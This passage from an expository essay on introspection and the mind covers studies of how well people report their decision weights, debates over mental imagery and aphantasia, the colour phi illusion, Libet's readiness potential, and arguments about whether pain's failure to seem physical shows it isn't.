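*V*(A) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉,

where *w*₁ is the weight of the first attribute and *a*₁ is how home A scores on it. Suppose that she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her, and a home that scores 0.3 and 1.0 is worth only 0.425. The model assumes that she will usually, but not always, choose the home with the higher value. A computer can work backward from her 100 choices to the weights that best explain them.

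People often simplify such choices, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models with three common shortcuts:

- deciding by a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute considered
- noting which option is better on an attribute, but not by how much

Combining these gave six possible methods, including the standard one with no shortcuts. Only 40 per cent of participants used the standard method. Earlier researchers had often assumed everybody did, so they may have blamed participants for errors in their own models. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choices, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of the simulated people and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

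After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. The table shows how well these reports matched the fitted models.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
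| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations for the weights are high, especially for homes. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty did worst, with an average prediction of 0.32.

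Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, well above the 17 per cent or so expected from guessing among six methods, but most got at least one shortcut wrong. For homes, the decision scientists predicted on average that 36 per cent would be completely right, which was almost exactly correct. People who had used a particular shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as people who had not.

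The task may have been too easy. About half the participants in the home studies decided by a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a perfect correlation. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, warn that long series of choices tire people and push them towards simple strategies they might not otherwise use. Their own method for comparing reported and actual weights needs only 14 choices, each between three homes. But Morris and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy after leaving out people who used one attribute. To check that people weren't just good at remembering which attributes they had ignored, they also calculated the correlations using only each person's three most important attributes. The averages were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films.

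The participants also had two advantages over the shoppers who chose stockings. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report on it later. The table of nine attributes also gave them a complete list of possible reasons. When someone visits a real flat, the smell of the hallway might influence her without occurring to her as a reason.

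### What the observers could not see

An accurate report doesn't have to come from introspection. A participant could look back over her choices, notice that she nearly always took the bigger home, and infer that she cared about size. Or she could assume that, like most people, she cares about size.

To test these explanations, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with someone who had already made the choices. The observer saw the same 100 pairs of options, learned which option the person chose in each, and then answered the same questions about how that person had decided. Observers earned more money for more accurate answers, while the original participants had earned nothing for accuracy.

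Observers' estimates matched the fitted weights less closely than participants' own reports did, even though observers had the same evidence and a stronger incentive. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). This suggests that participants were not just drawing conclusions from their choices or from common knowledge about homes. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films. Participants were also better at identifying the method, but by a smaller and statistically less certain margin.

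The observers' score for homes is rather high, so much of what people can say about their choices is available to anyone who watches them choose, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. But the people making the choices scored higher than the observers, which is evidence that they also have some other source of knowledge.

That source may be what participants already knew about themselves, rather than introspection of the choice. A participant might already have known that she hates small homes, while an observer could learn this only from her choices. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their choices, and observers similar in age and background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers. These results make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because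 a dislike of small homes needn't depend on experience or background.

Someone could also know her method because she adopted it on purpose. A participant faced with 100 tables might decide to go by price and then do so. She would know this in a way that no observer could, because she would remember her intention, but that memory would not show her how her mind compares two prices.

Carruthers could accept this result too. He thinks people interpret themselves using their silent speech and feelings as well as their behaviour, whereas the observers had only the behaviour. If a participant remembers thinking "that kitchen is awful", she has evidence about her weights that the observer lacks, even if she has to interpret it. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people know no more about their choices than an observer does, but it doesn't show whether they know their decisions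 directly.

### Which parts of a choice people know

People can report fairly well how much they cared about features they were deliberately comparing. They are less good at saying how they combined those features, for example whether, when choosing between two homes, they considered how much bigger one was or only that it was bigger. Morris and colleagues doubt that people could say anything useful about the finer details, such as how evidence for each option builds up in the brain until they choose one.

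People are worst at reporting influences they would never think of as reasons, such as the position of a pair of stockings or a word they had learned earlier. Morris and colleagues did not ask about influences of this kind, so their results are compatible with the stockings study. A shopper could know how much she cared about softness and price and still not know that she was drawn to a pair because it was on the right.

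They suggest an experiment to address both questions. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes in ways they would find hard to predict. If participants could report how a cue had changed their weights, shared theories could not easily explain their accuracy. If they could report their weights but not the cue's effect, that would support the idea that people know what they cared about without knowing what made them care.

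People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance in the studies of homes and films. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves. So someone who feels that she understands her own motives well has little reason to trust her explanations more than other people's.

The woman with the large pizza may well be right that she cared more about getting enough to eat than about the price. But she can't reliably say whether she would have ordered the medium if it had been at the top of the menu. The restaurant could find out by printing two versions of the menu and comparing what people order.

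## Does the form of an experience show the form of the process behind it?

People who try to remember how many windows their home has often picture the house and count. It seems to them that they are looking at something like a picture, with the front door in the middle and the bedroom windows above it, and they may well conclude that their brain is using a picture too. The man who took understanding speech to be a single step similarly assumed that the process would have the same form as the experience.

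The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* calls the view that mental images are like pictures "pictorialism", though pictorialists don't believe that there are literal pictures inside the skull. Its main rival, descriptionalism, holds that the brain represents an imagined object in something more like sentences. In the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's version of pictorialism, a representation is picture-like if its parts stand for parts of the object and the distances between them correspond to distances on the object. A map of an island has this format. The sentence "The hut is north of the well" does not, because the spacing between its words doesn't correspond to the distance between the hut and the well.

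Picturing a house can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about the vehicle of the experience, not its content. Psychologists therefore looked for indirect evidence, starting with how long people take to perform tasks with their mental images.

### Turning and scanning

Shepard and Metzler reported the best-known result in *Mental rotation of three-dimensional objects* (1971). They showed participants pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes and asked whether the two objects had the same shape, with one turned to a different angle, or were mirror images. The time participants took to recognize that two objects had the same shape rose linearly with the angle between them, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. Participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

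These times are some evidence about the process. Suppose a computer stored the position of each corner of an object as a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*. To turn the object through an angle θ, it could calculate each new position as

*x*′ = *x* cos θ − *y* sin θ

*y*′ = *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ.

A computer can rotate a shape in one step by applying formulas to a list of numbers that describes it, which takes as long for 10 degrees as for 170. People took longer to mentally rotate a shape through a larger angle, which suggests that they went through the positions in between, as they said. But a computer could also go through those positions by applying the same formulas one degree at a time, so the result favours a gradual process without showing that the process uses pictures.

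People can't have been turning a simple copy of the drawing either. Spinning a drawing on a table doesn't show the back of the object. If people had been using a copy, they should have been quicker when spinning the page was enough to make the two drawings match. They were no quicker then than when one object was turned in depth.

Distance has a similar effect. In an experiment from *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball, 1978), people memorized a map of an imaginary island with landmarks such as a hut and a well. They then pictured the map from memory, focused on one landmark and pressed a button when they had "found" another. The further apart the landmarks were, the longer people took. In the same series, distance mattered even when the same amount of material lay between the landmarks, and people took longer to scan images that seemed larger to them.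 Distance had no effect when people did not have to consult their images.

Kosslyn took the results to show that images have a spatial format, because a list of facts about the island contains no distance to cross. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose case against picture theories includes *Mental imagery* (2002), had a simpler explanation based on people's knowledge that it takes longer to look across a larger distance. When asked to scan an image, they simulate what seeing the map would be like and let more time pass for longer distances. Pylyshyn called this knowledge "tacit" because people can use it without being able to state it. Imagining a walk to the next town also takes longer than imagining a walk to the end of the street, but we wouldn't conclude that the brain contains a scale model of the area.

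On Pylyshyn's account, a brain that stored the map as a list of coordinates would produce the same times as one that stored it as a picture. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, however regular the times are. His account also explains why distance stopped affecting the times when people did not have to use their images. He reported the same result when people pictured a scene without being asked to imagine scanning across it.

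Borst and Kosslyn (2008) tested this explanation by comparing how people scan images with how they scan things in front of them. In one kind of scanning task, people see a dot on a screen. The dot disappears, an arrow appears, and they say whether it points to where the dot was. They take longer when the dot was further from the arrow, even though the question does not mention scanning. Borst and Kosslyn also found that scanning rates in imagery and perception were highly correlated. To simulate this, a person would need to know how fast she scans real scenes compared with other people, which seems unlikely. But a critic could say that people were moving their attention across the real screen, which has a spatial layout whatever format the brain uses.

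Some effects of imagery are even harder to simulate. *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) describes experiments in which people's pupils shrank when they imagined a bright light. People can't shrink their pupils at will, so this is good evidence that imagining shares some of its machinery with seeing, though not evidence about whether that machinery uses pictures. Monzel and colleagues add that performance on scanning tasks is usually unrelated to how vivid people say their images are. The tasks therefore do not seem to measure the quality that makes an image feel like a picture.

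### Maps in the visual cortex

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) argued in reply to Pylyshyn that tacit knowledge was not a complete explanation and that knowledge about the brain would be crucial. The early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, contains a picture-like but distorted map of what the eyes see, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points. If people used this map when they imagined an island, distances in their image could correspond to distances across the surface of the brain.

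*Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* notes that activity in the early visual cortex rises when people imagine something, and that researchers can decode what they are imagining. To do this, researchers train a computer program on brain scans labelled with what the person was imagining, then test whether it can label new scans better than chance. In some studies, a program trained on scans of people *seeing* things could also be used to decode what people were imagining. This result, called cross-decoding, suggests that the brain represents seen and imagined objects in partly the same way.

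A decoder can pick up activity that plays no part in producing the image, so researchers have also tried interfering with the early visual cortex. In 1999, Kosslyn and his colleagues applied magnetic pulses to it before people compared sets of stripes. The pulses slowed people down whether they saw the stripes or pictured them. *Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* reports that making the visual cortex less excitable with a weak electric current strengthened people's imagery. Both results suggest that the area affects imagery in people with healthy brains.

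But some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the early visual cortex to receive signals from the eyes, can still form mental images. Monzel and colleagues report that one group of researchers therefore denies that imagery requires the early visual cortex, and gives a central role to a region in the left temporal lobe. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* suggests that the early visual cortex may become involved only when a task requires fine detail. That would explain some of the conflict between studies and mean that different images depend on different areas.

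Many mental images have little fine detail. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* asks whether the branches stay in fixed positions when someone imagines a tree, and cites a study in which most people who freely imagined a scene left out many such details. Unless it is blurred, a photograph of a tree has to show each branch somewhere, but a description can leave the branches out. People who say that their mental images are like pictures may therefore be overstating the similarity, even when they are only describing their experience.

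Even if the early visual cortex were active every time someone formed an image, its layout might not matter. A library might shelve its books on France next to its books on Spain, matching the map of Europe, but a reader who finds her books through the catalogue doesn't use that arrangement. Sounds provide a real example. According to *Decoding sound content in the early visual cortex of aphantasic participants*, researchers can decode which sounds people are hearing from activity in the early visual cortex, and can do so more accurately in people blind from birth than in blindfolded sighted people. In people who have never seen, this activity presumably carries information about the sounds without forming pictures in their minds.

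### People who see no pictures

An estimated 3 to 5 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning that they report little or no visual imagery. About 0.7 per cent of people report none at all. If a lack of pictures in experience meant a lack of pictures in the brain, people with aphantasia should have trouble with tasks that depend on a picture-like format. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that they perform quite typically on several tasks that psychologists thought required images, including mental rotation. Either people can do these tasks without a picture-like format, or people with aphantasia use one without experiencing it.

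Experiments with coloured glasses suggest that people with aphantasia are not just describing ordinary images differently. The glasses show a red pattern to one eye and a blue pattern to the other. People usually see only one of the two at a time, and they are more likely to see the red one if they have just imagined it. Monzel and colleagues report that this effect is stronger in people who say their images are more vivid, but that the relation disappears when the comparison includes only people with ordinary imagery. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether someone forms an image at all.

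Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, studied brain activity as people with aphantasia tried to form an image. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*, reports that they compared 14 people with aphantasia, whose lack of imagery they had confirmed with the test of two patterns, with 18 people who had ordinary imagery. In a scanner, each person looked at coloured, striped patches. At other times, they tried to imagine a patch on the left or right in response to a cue, then rated its vividness from 1 to 4. People with aphantasia gave average ratings of about 1.

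Chang and colleagues could decode which pattern people were trying to imagine equally well in both groups. The groups differed in three other ways:

- Cross-decoding between seeing and imagining worked for people with ordinary imagery and failed for people with aphantasia.
- When people with ordinary imagery imagined a patch on the left, the right side of the visual cortex responded more, as it does in seeing. In people with aphantasia, the side that responded more was the same side as the patch.
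- The visual cortex of people with aphantasia responded less to patterns they actually saw.

Chang and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia have an imagery-related representation in their visual cortex, but that it contains less sensory information or holds that information in a changed form. *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a statement from UNSW, where some of the researchers work, goes further and describes any images that people with aphantasia produce as unconscious.

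In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) object to calling this imagery. According to Monzel and colleagues, Scholz and others would require an unconscious visual image to occur in the visual system, vary with what the person is imagining, and resemble the brain's representation of the same thing when seen. The signals that Chang and colleagues found meet the first two requirements but not the third.

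In *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, Blomkvist gives two possible explanations for the failure of cross-decoding. The signals might represent something other than the pattern people saw, or they might represent the same pattern in another format. Either way, it is hard to see how an unconscious image could help someone with aphantasia do a task that other people do with a conscious one. If the format is different, Blomkvist also wonders why we should call the representation an image.

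A decoder can use anything that reliably differs between trials. If someone silently says "green, left" each time she sees one cue and "red, right" each time she sees another, her words might affect her visual cortex, much as sounds do. Dolan reports that people with aphantasia showed more activity in areas connected with language and hearing, which fits this explanation. People might also have moved their eyes differently for different patterns, as the researchers did not track eye movements in the scanner.

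More recent evidence does not settle the matter. In *Aphantasia*, a conference poster presented in May, Hong and Yoon (2026) report scanning four people, three of whom had aphantasia. From the scans, they could decode the angle of striped patterns that all four had seen, remembered or imagined. Hong and Yoon suggest that people with aphantasia form ordinary representations but do not experience them. However, three people with aphantasia is a very small sample, and the poster's summary does not report whether cross-decoding worked. The cue for what to imagine was an arrow with a visible angle, so Hong and Yoon would also have to rule out that the decoder was detecting the angle of the arrow people saw.

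The disagreement may partly arise from treating aphantasia as one condition. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, proposes that the word covers a range of imagery deficits, each sparing different abilities. Some people with aphantasia might then have a sense of where things are without picturing their colour or shape, and a group average could hide this.

The report "I see no picture" is therefore poor evidence that a person's visual cortex carries no information about what she is trying to imagine. It is better evidence that her brain is doing something different from the brains of people who say they see one. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the two groups differed in whether the decoder could use the same patterns of brain activity for imagining as for seeing. Someone who sees no picture could hardly have worked out from her experience that the difference lay there.

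### A change of colour that comes too early

A similar question arises about time. If someone sees a ball hit a window and then sees the glass break, it seems obvious that her brain must have represented the hit before the break.

In 1976, the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a red spot on a screen and then, 200 milliseconds later, a green spot a short distance away. People saw a single spot move from one place to the other and change abruptly from red to green about halfway. They could use a pointer to show where it had changed. This illusion is called colour phi. Nothing on the screen moved, and the green light came on only where the movement seemed to end. The brain can't foresee the green flash, so it must have produced the change at the halfway point after detecting the green spot.

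Touch can produce the same puzzle. If a device taps someone's wrist five times, then taps near her elbow twice and on her upper arm three times, the taps can seem to move up her arm in equal steps. Even the second tap seems to land above the wrist. But if the device stops after the first five taps, she feels them all at the wrist. Later taps must therefore affect where earlier ones seem to have been.

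In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne explain these illusions by distinguishing the time a brain event represents from the time at which the event occurs. They compare the brain with the British Empire before the telegraph. In January 1815, British soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans, fifteen days after a peace treaty was signed in Belgium. A commander in Calcutta who received news of the battle before news of the treaty could still tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first. The brain probably doesn't date its signals, but it could work out the order by comparing their contents, as a film editor matches a soundtrack to the pictures. Similarly, a listener who hears "B happened after A" understands that A came first, even though B was mentioned first.

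If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, the brain could represent the end of the movement before it represented the middle, and the movement would still seem to go from beginning to end. The order in an experience would be part of its content, like the green of an after-image, and its vehicle would not need to have the same order.

The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued that time is an exception. He agreed that perceiving a colour does not require a coloured perception. But he thought that to see one event precede another, a person must see the first and then see the second while somehow recollecting the first. The two perceptions must therefore occur in the same order as the events they represent. This is plausible when a ball breaks a window, because the person sees the ball hit before there is any broken glass to see.

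Dennett and Kinsbourne accept part of this. To tell whether a spot is moving left or right, the visual system has to register which position's light arrived first. But once some part of the system has detected "left to right", it can pass on that result without replaying the two positions in order. They cite experiments in which people could easily distinguish pairs of sounds or flashes that differed only in order, although the intervals were too short for them to say which had come first. The brain had evidently used the order to tell the pairs apart.

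A defender of Mellor could say that the brain delays the experience until it has prepared the whole sequence, then runs it in the right order. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this explanation "Stalinesque", after Stalin's show trials, because the person accurately remembers something that the brain staged. In the "Orwellian" alternative, the person first experiences two separate spots, and the brain then rewrites the memory, as the Ministry of Truth rewrites history in George Orwell's *1984*.

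Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that we can't decide between these explanations by asking people to press a button as soon as they experience the red spot. They expect that a green spot arriving 200 milliseconds later would hardly affect how quickly people pressed it, which seems to rule out a delay before people become conscious of the red spot. But a defender of the Stalinesque explanation can say that the person pressed the button before she was conscious of the red spot. Because both explanations fit whatever she does or says, they conclude that there is no fact about which is right.

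A serious objection to that conclusion is that two explanations can fit all the available evidence when only one of them is true, and a better theory of consciousness might one day give us a reason to choose between them. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply in effect that the choice makes sense only if information becomes conscious at a particular place or moment in the brain, and they think there is no such place or moment.

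On both explanations of colour phi, the brain creates the middle of the sequence last, so things seem to happen in a different order from the one in which the brain worked them out. On the Stalinesque explanation, the brain detects the red spot, then the green spot, and only then produces the movement and puts it in between. On the Orwellian explanation, it does the same thing in memory.

### When similarity of form is evidence

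Over longer periods, the order of experiences is a much better guide to the order of the processes behind them. Dennett and Kinsbourne estimate that the brain's revisions take up to several hundred milliseconds. If a woman thinks about her sister and, a minute later, about dinner, the processes behind the first thought almost certainly began first, provided she remembers the thoughts correctly. But if she says she saw a flash 50 milliseconds before she felt a tap, her experience is not a reliable guide to which process began first.

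To test whether mental rotation goes through stages in the way people describe, we need a prediction that would probably fail if it did not. Researchers have tested one by asking people to imagine a shape turning and then showing them a test shape partway through. People recognized the test shape quickly if it appeared at the angle the imagined shape should have reached by then, however far that was from the starting position. They took longer the further it was from the expected angle. This is good evidence that the process goes through intermediate angles, because the result would be much less likely if people merely waited longer before answering questions about larger turns. It does not show whether the brain stores each angle as a picture.

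To test for a picture-like format, researchers could interfere with part of a spatial map in the brain and see whether people lose the corresponding part of their image. In 1992, Martha Farah and her colleagues reported something close to this in a woman who had one occipital lobe removed to treat her epilepsy. Such surgery removes the half of the early visual cortex that represents one side of the visual field. Afterwards, the largest image she could form was narrower than before, but no shorter. We would expect this if she had been using the layout of the visual cortex to form images.

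But she had also lost sight on one side, so she knew what it was like to see a narrower scene, and Pylyshyn could say that she was simulating that. To answer him, researchers would need to find a change in someone's imagery that the person could not have learned from changes in their sight. Experience has sometimes revealed structure in the visual system, as with colour matching and migraine aura, but researchers could check that structure by other means.

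## If no mechanism is felt, does it follow that there is none?

A name that a woman couldn't remember at lunch may come to her hours later, while she is washing up. She has no sense of anything having brought it back, and she might say that it came out of nowhere. To reach that conclusion from her experience, she would have to go through these claims:

1. It does not seem to her that anything caused the name to come.
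2. It seems to her that nothing caused the name to come.
3. Nothing caused the name to come.

"It does not seem to her that anything caused it" means only that she does not experience the name as caused, and it would be just as true if she had never wondered about causes. "It seems to her that nothing caused it" means that she experiences the name as uncaused. That experience could be an illusion, so the name might still have had a cause.

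### The head under the cloth

Armstrong, in *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968), used a stage trick to explain how people mistake not perceiving something for perceiving that it is absent. A woman sits in front of a black backdrop with a black cloth over her head. The audience can't tell the cloth from the backdrop, so they don't see her head, and she appears to them to have no head.

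Failing to notice something is evidence that it is absent only if one would probably have noticed it. Inferring absence is tempting because it is often harmless. Someone who looks in a well-lit fridge and sees no milk can safely conclude that there isn't any. If she would overlook a bottle one time in twenty, she is 20 times as likely to see no milk when there is none as when there is some. But if she looks at a glass of water and sees no bacteria, the likelihood ratio is 1, because she would see none either way.

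Introspection can't detect the process that retrieved a name, just as the naked eye can't see bacteria. In *Matter and Consciousness*, Churchland (1999) discusses the claim that nothing comes between a sensation and a person's judgement about it. He grants that we are not aware of anything in between, but replies that this "means nothing", since on any theory much of what the mind does must be inaccessible to introspection.

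### Does choosing seem uncaused?

The woman who ordered the large pizza may feel that nothing made her do it and that she could just as well have ordered the medium. Spinoza's explanation in the *Ethics* (1677) was that people think they are free because they are aware of what they want and do but ignorant of the causes. In a letter, he imagined a thrown stone that becomes conscious in mid-air. Aware only of its own effort to keep moving, the stone would believe that it was flying because it wanted to.

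Spinoza's diagnosis shows only that people could feel free in this way whether or not their choices had causes, because a person whose choice had no cause would also fail to find one. So the feeling is no evidence either way. His belief that everything has a cause rests on other grounds.

Philosophers disagree about what the feeling is. John Searle describes a "gap" in deciding, where a person does not experience her reasons as enough to settle what she will do. This could mean that she experiences nothing as settling it, or that she experiences it as unsettled. Terry Horgan and his colleagues think people often confuse the two. They hold that an action seems to come from the person herself and does not seem to result from states inside her, such as her desires. But they deny that it therefore seems *not* to result from such states.

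John Stuart Mill raised a different doubt in 1865. He argued that a person can be conscious of what she is doing or feeling, but not of what she is able to do. The woman can't have felt that she was able to order the medium pizza, because she didn't order it. Her belief that she could have ordered it may come from having ordered it on other days, when she wanted it more, rather than from introspecting the choice.

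Surveys of people without philosophical training have not settled whether we experience our choices as undetermined by earlier events. In 2004, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people what they had in mind when they thought "I could have chosen otherwise" after a hard decision. Most said that they would have chosen differently only if something else had been different, such as the considerations that came to mind. In 2013, Oisín Deery and colleagues reported that people tended to describe their experience of choosing as incompatible with the choice having been determined by earlier events. Both studies asked participants to translate a feeling into a claim about causation, so their answers may reflect their own theories or the wording of the questions.

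A simpler description may fit most everyday choices. People feel a push when they are shoved through a door, but not when they walk through it. If the woman in the restaurant means that nobody forced her when she says "nothing made me do it", she is right, but her choice could still have had any number of causes.

### Libet's clock

In 1983, the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published an experiment that many people took to show that the feeling of choosing is an illusion. Volunteers flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the "readiness potential", a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. The change is too faint to detect reliably in a single movement,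 so the researchers averaged the recordings from about 40 movements at a time.

When people moved without planning to in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, roughly 350 milliseconds after the potential began. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act, though he thought the person might still have time to veto it.

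Libet's conclusion depends on treating the start of the readiness potential as the start of a decision. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed another explanation in 2012. In their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down, and a movement begins when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Over each short interval Δ*t*, the activity *x* changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*.

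Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity back down. ξ is a random number, and *c* sets the size of the random changes.

The model includes no decision to move half a second before the movement. Yet if researchers line up many simulated runs at the moment activity crosses the threshold and average the activity before it, they get a slow rise that resembles the readiness potential. Similarly, if someone averaged the prices of many shares over the weeks before each first reached £10, they would see a steady climb, even if each day's change had been random. This is because they had picked only periods that ended at £10.

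Schurger and colleagues tested the model by playing a click while people waited to move and asking them to respond to it as fast as they could. If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when the click comes, and people should then respond faster. The fastest responses did follow a drift in the same direction as the readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict. On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people report the urge.

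Neither interpretation supports the claim that these movements had no cause. Libet's results suggest that unconscious preparation caused them, and in Schurger's model random fluctuations help determine when they happen. But the results contradict the feeling of choosing only if that feeling represents the movement as having no earlier cause. If a volunteer merely didn't experience such a cause, the electrodes detected something that she hadn't noticed but that her experience hadn't ruled out.

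The results could also threaten the more modest belief that her conscious decision started the movement. On Libet's interpretation, the decision came too late to start it. On Schurger's, the decision could coincide with the brain's commitment to move, though the timing alone doesn't show that being conscious of the decision made any difference.

The reported times are not very reliable. In 2009, William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep shortly after people pressed a button, which made the press seem to happen slightly later than it did. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press, even though they had decided before it sounded. They must have partly inferred when they had decided from when they seemed to have acted. Introspection is a poor guide to differences of a fraction of a second, as it is with the order of a flash and a tap.

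A wrist movement at an arbitrary moment is also an odd example of a choice. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) had people choose between two charities for a large donation. The readiness potential appeared when the choice didn't affect the outcome and was largely absent when it did. So even if Libet was right about wrist movements, his results might not extend to someone deciding whether to take a job.

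### A toothache does not seem physical

A toothache doesn't seem to be a lot of cells passing signals to each other, however closely a person attends to it, and many people conclude that it isn't. Armstrong wanted to answer this argument. His opponents said that mental processes do not appear to be physical processes in the brain, so a materialist, who thinks the mind is wholly physical, would have to admit that introspection at least gives the illusion that materialism is false. Armstrong agreed that the illusion exists and argued that we should expect it even if materialism is true. Introspection does not reveal the neurons, and people then think of the toothache as having none, just as the audience in the headless woman illusion does not see the woman's head and takes her to have none.

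Paul Churchland defends materialism with examples from physics. A warm bath doesn't feel like a huge number of fast-moving molecules, but its heat consists of their motion. Light is an electromagnetic wave, though no one could tell this by looking at it. In 1990, he and Patricia Churchland imagined a man who waves a magnet in a dark room to test whether light is an electromagnetic wave. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so he decides that light must be something else. The waves are of the right kind, but their frequency is hundreds of trillions of times too low for anyone to see.

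These examples show that something can be physical without seeming so. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that they can't answer every objection to identifying pain with a brain process. As his opponent J. J. C. Smart reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, Kripke's argument starts from what seems possible rather than from what introspection fails to reveal. It seems possible for molecules to move quickly without there being any heat. Kripke thought that this is not really possible, because heat is the motion of molecules. He thought that people who imagine it are really imagining fast-moving molecules with nobody there to feel them as hot, and so confuse heat with the feeling of heat.

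It also seems possible for the brain process to occur without any pain. A materialist would like to say that people are only imagining the process without the *feeling* of pain. That kind of explanation works for heat, which can exist unfelt, but pain is the feeling itself, so without the feeling there is no pain. Kripke illustrated this by imagining God creating the world. To make heat, God needs only to set molecules moving, though making creatures who can feel it takes more work. If God could make the brain process and still have to do something more to make it painful, the process and the pain would be different things.

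Smart replies that a pain can occur without being felt as one. A materialist can think of consciousness as the brain's perception of its own states, much as a person with her eyes shut can sense how far her elbow is bent. On this view, someone absorbed in her work might register a damaged tooth, and be agitated by it, without being aware of either. Kripke would probably deny that she was in pain until she noticed, and this seems hard to settle without first agreeing on what "pain" means.

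Churchland tries to show that a person can think she is in pain when she isn't. In one example, interrogators press a hot iron briefly against a captured spy's back nineteen times, then secretly use an ice cube. The spy will almost certainly think he feels pain for a moment, but he soon notices that this feeling is different. Churchland asks why he would change his mind a few seconds later if the sensation had really been pain. Perhaps his fear made the ice hurt at first, and then the sensation itself changed. Even if Churchland is right, the spy has only misjudged how he felt. Kripke can accept such errors, because his claim is about how a state feels, not whether people always judge it correctly.

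Kripke's argument is harder to answer than the argument from introspection, but it assumes that what seems possible is a guide to what is possible. It also doesn't support the argument from introspection, because even if everything that feels like pain is pain, pain may have features that nobody feels. For example, a person may know that her pain throbs without knowing that it is located between her ears.

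### Does having a pain reveal what pain is?

Someone who wants to conclude that pain isn't physical because it doesn't seem physical needs a further premise. Philosophers call it "revelation", the thesis that having an experience discloses the nature of that experience. With it, the argument becomes valid:

1. A person in pain can know the whole nature of her pain just by having it.
2. If pain were a brain process, being a brain process would be part of its nature.
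3. She cannot know just by having the pain that it is a brain process.
4. Therefore, pain is not a brain process.

Revelation is the thesis that introspection shows everything about the nature of an experience. If this were true of pain, failing to find neurons through introspection would prove that pain does not consist of their activity.

Knowing how a pain hurts is different from knowing what the hurting consists of, but the thesis of revelation has some appeal. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that when he saw a colour, he knew it perfectly and completely, and that no further knowledge of the colour itself was possible, even in theory. People may feel the same about pain, since they don't need a scientist to explain how a toothache hurts. David Lewis, who thought that materialists must reject revelation, suggested that people confuse knowing what an experience is like with knowing its essence.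 A person who has had toothache can recognize it, remember it and imagine having it again, and could do all this without knowing what it is made of.

A weaker version of revelation is easier to believe. Perhaps having a pain reveals *part* of its nature, such as its unpleasantness. But then being a brain process could belong to the part that isn't revealed, and the argument no longer works. Defending the full version requires showing that nothing about pain is hidden. Reporting that you notice nothing hidden doesn't show this, because the audience in the theatre could say the same.

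Materialists still need to explain why introspection leaves out so much. McGinn, in *An Argument Against Materialism*, imagines a world in which people in pain feel their brains to be in a certain state and realize that this is what pain is. In our world they don't, and a dualist can say this is what we should expect if pain is not physical. This challenge has some force, because if materialism made it likely that people would sense their neurons as neurons, their failure to do so would count against it. But our other bodily senses give little reason to expect this. A person who senses the angle of her elbow does not sense the muscle receptors that provide the information, and nobody infers from this that her elbow is non-physical.

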